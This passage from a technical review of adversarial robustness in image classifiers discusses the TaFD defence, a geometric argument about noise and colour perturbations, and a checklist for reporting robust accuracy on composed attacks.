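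These results are weighted averages over separate attacks, not accuracies on compositions. They aren't accuracies on the union either, because a model could average 52% over 21 attacks without classifying any image correctly under all of them. One baseline cycles through the attacks in a fixed order across training steps, but each image still receives only one kind of change. Wang and colleagues could add compositions to the bandit's options, although pairs alone would add 210.

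*TaFD* gives a geometric reason for the conflict between noise and colour. Suppose that, to tell the classes apart, a classifier needs a loss gradient with a certain component along some direction u, and that u makes an angle φ with the directions in which colour changes move the image. To be completely insensitive to small colour changes, it also needs the gradient to be perpendicular to all those directions. The shortest gradient that meets both requirements has 1/sin φ times the Euclidean length of the shortest that meets only the first. At 30 degrees it is twice as long, so faint noise can raise the loss twice as fast. This applies to very small changes and to complete insensitivity, which a classifier may not need if colour changes are bounded.

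*TaFD* groups the training attacks into six domains by how they change an image's spatial frequencies. Noise mostly changes fine detail, while colour changes shift large areas together. A small classifier assigns each incoming image to a domain, and the network sends the image's features through the layers trained for that domain. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-34 network, *TaFD* averaged 60.2% accuracy over seven noise and colour attacks, against 54.7% for the best competing method. Over a broader set of five attacks that included flow, it averaged 53.6% against 47.9%.

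All of these tests used one attack at a time. This is an important gap because a recoloured photograph with added noise carries traces of two domains but is processed by the layers for only one. *TaFD* tested an adversary that tries to mislead the domain classifier. The adversary often succeeded without lowering accuracy, but it could make only one kind of change. A colour change followed by noise would be a more revealing test. Among recent defences, NAPPure was tested against several kinds of perturbation at once, each at reduced strength.

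### What a report should state

Because these choices affect the result so strongly, a robust accuracy on a composed set needs the following alongside it:

1. The components and their formulas, including the interpolation rule and the filling of borders. "Contrast" alone could mean scaling around black or around a middle grey.
2. The order, or the set of orders the adversary may choose from.
3. Every interval with its units, any shared budget, and the reason for the limits. Wang and colleagues adjusted the strength of most attacks until a pretrained network's accuracy fell between 20% and 60%. This keeps the test informative, but it fits the limits to one network, not to what people accept.
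4. Where clipping happens, and whether the attacked images still fool the model after rounding to whole pixel values.
5. The search effort: steps, restarts, grid points, orders tried and the rule for stopping. Effort and limits must also be separate. *TaFD* notes that its colour attacks lack explicit bounds, so extra steps could produce larger changes as well as a better search.
6. Accuracy on unaltered images, on each component alone and on the union, all with comparable searches. Without these figures, nobody can tell whether a low score comes from the combination or from one strong component.
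7. The altered images that the model saw in training, and how much the results vary across training runs and attack runs.
8. The perceptual checks, with results for the corners of the parameter box and for the worst images that the attack found, and whether people or a computed measure made the judgement.
9. Whether the figure comes from an attack or a certificate. For a certificate, the report should add whether it covers every parameter value or only random draws, its chance of error, and whether it applies to the network itself or to a smoothed version.
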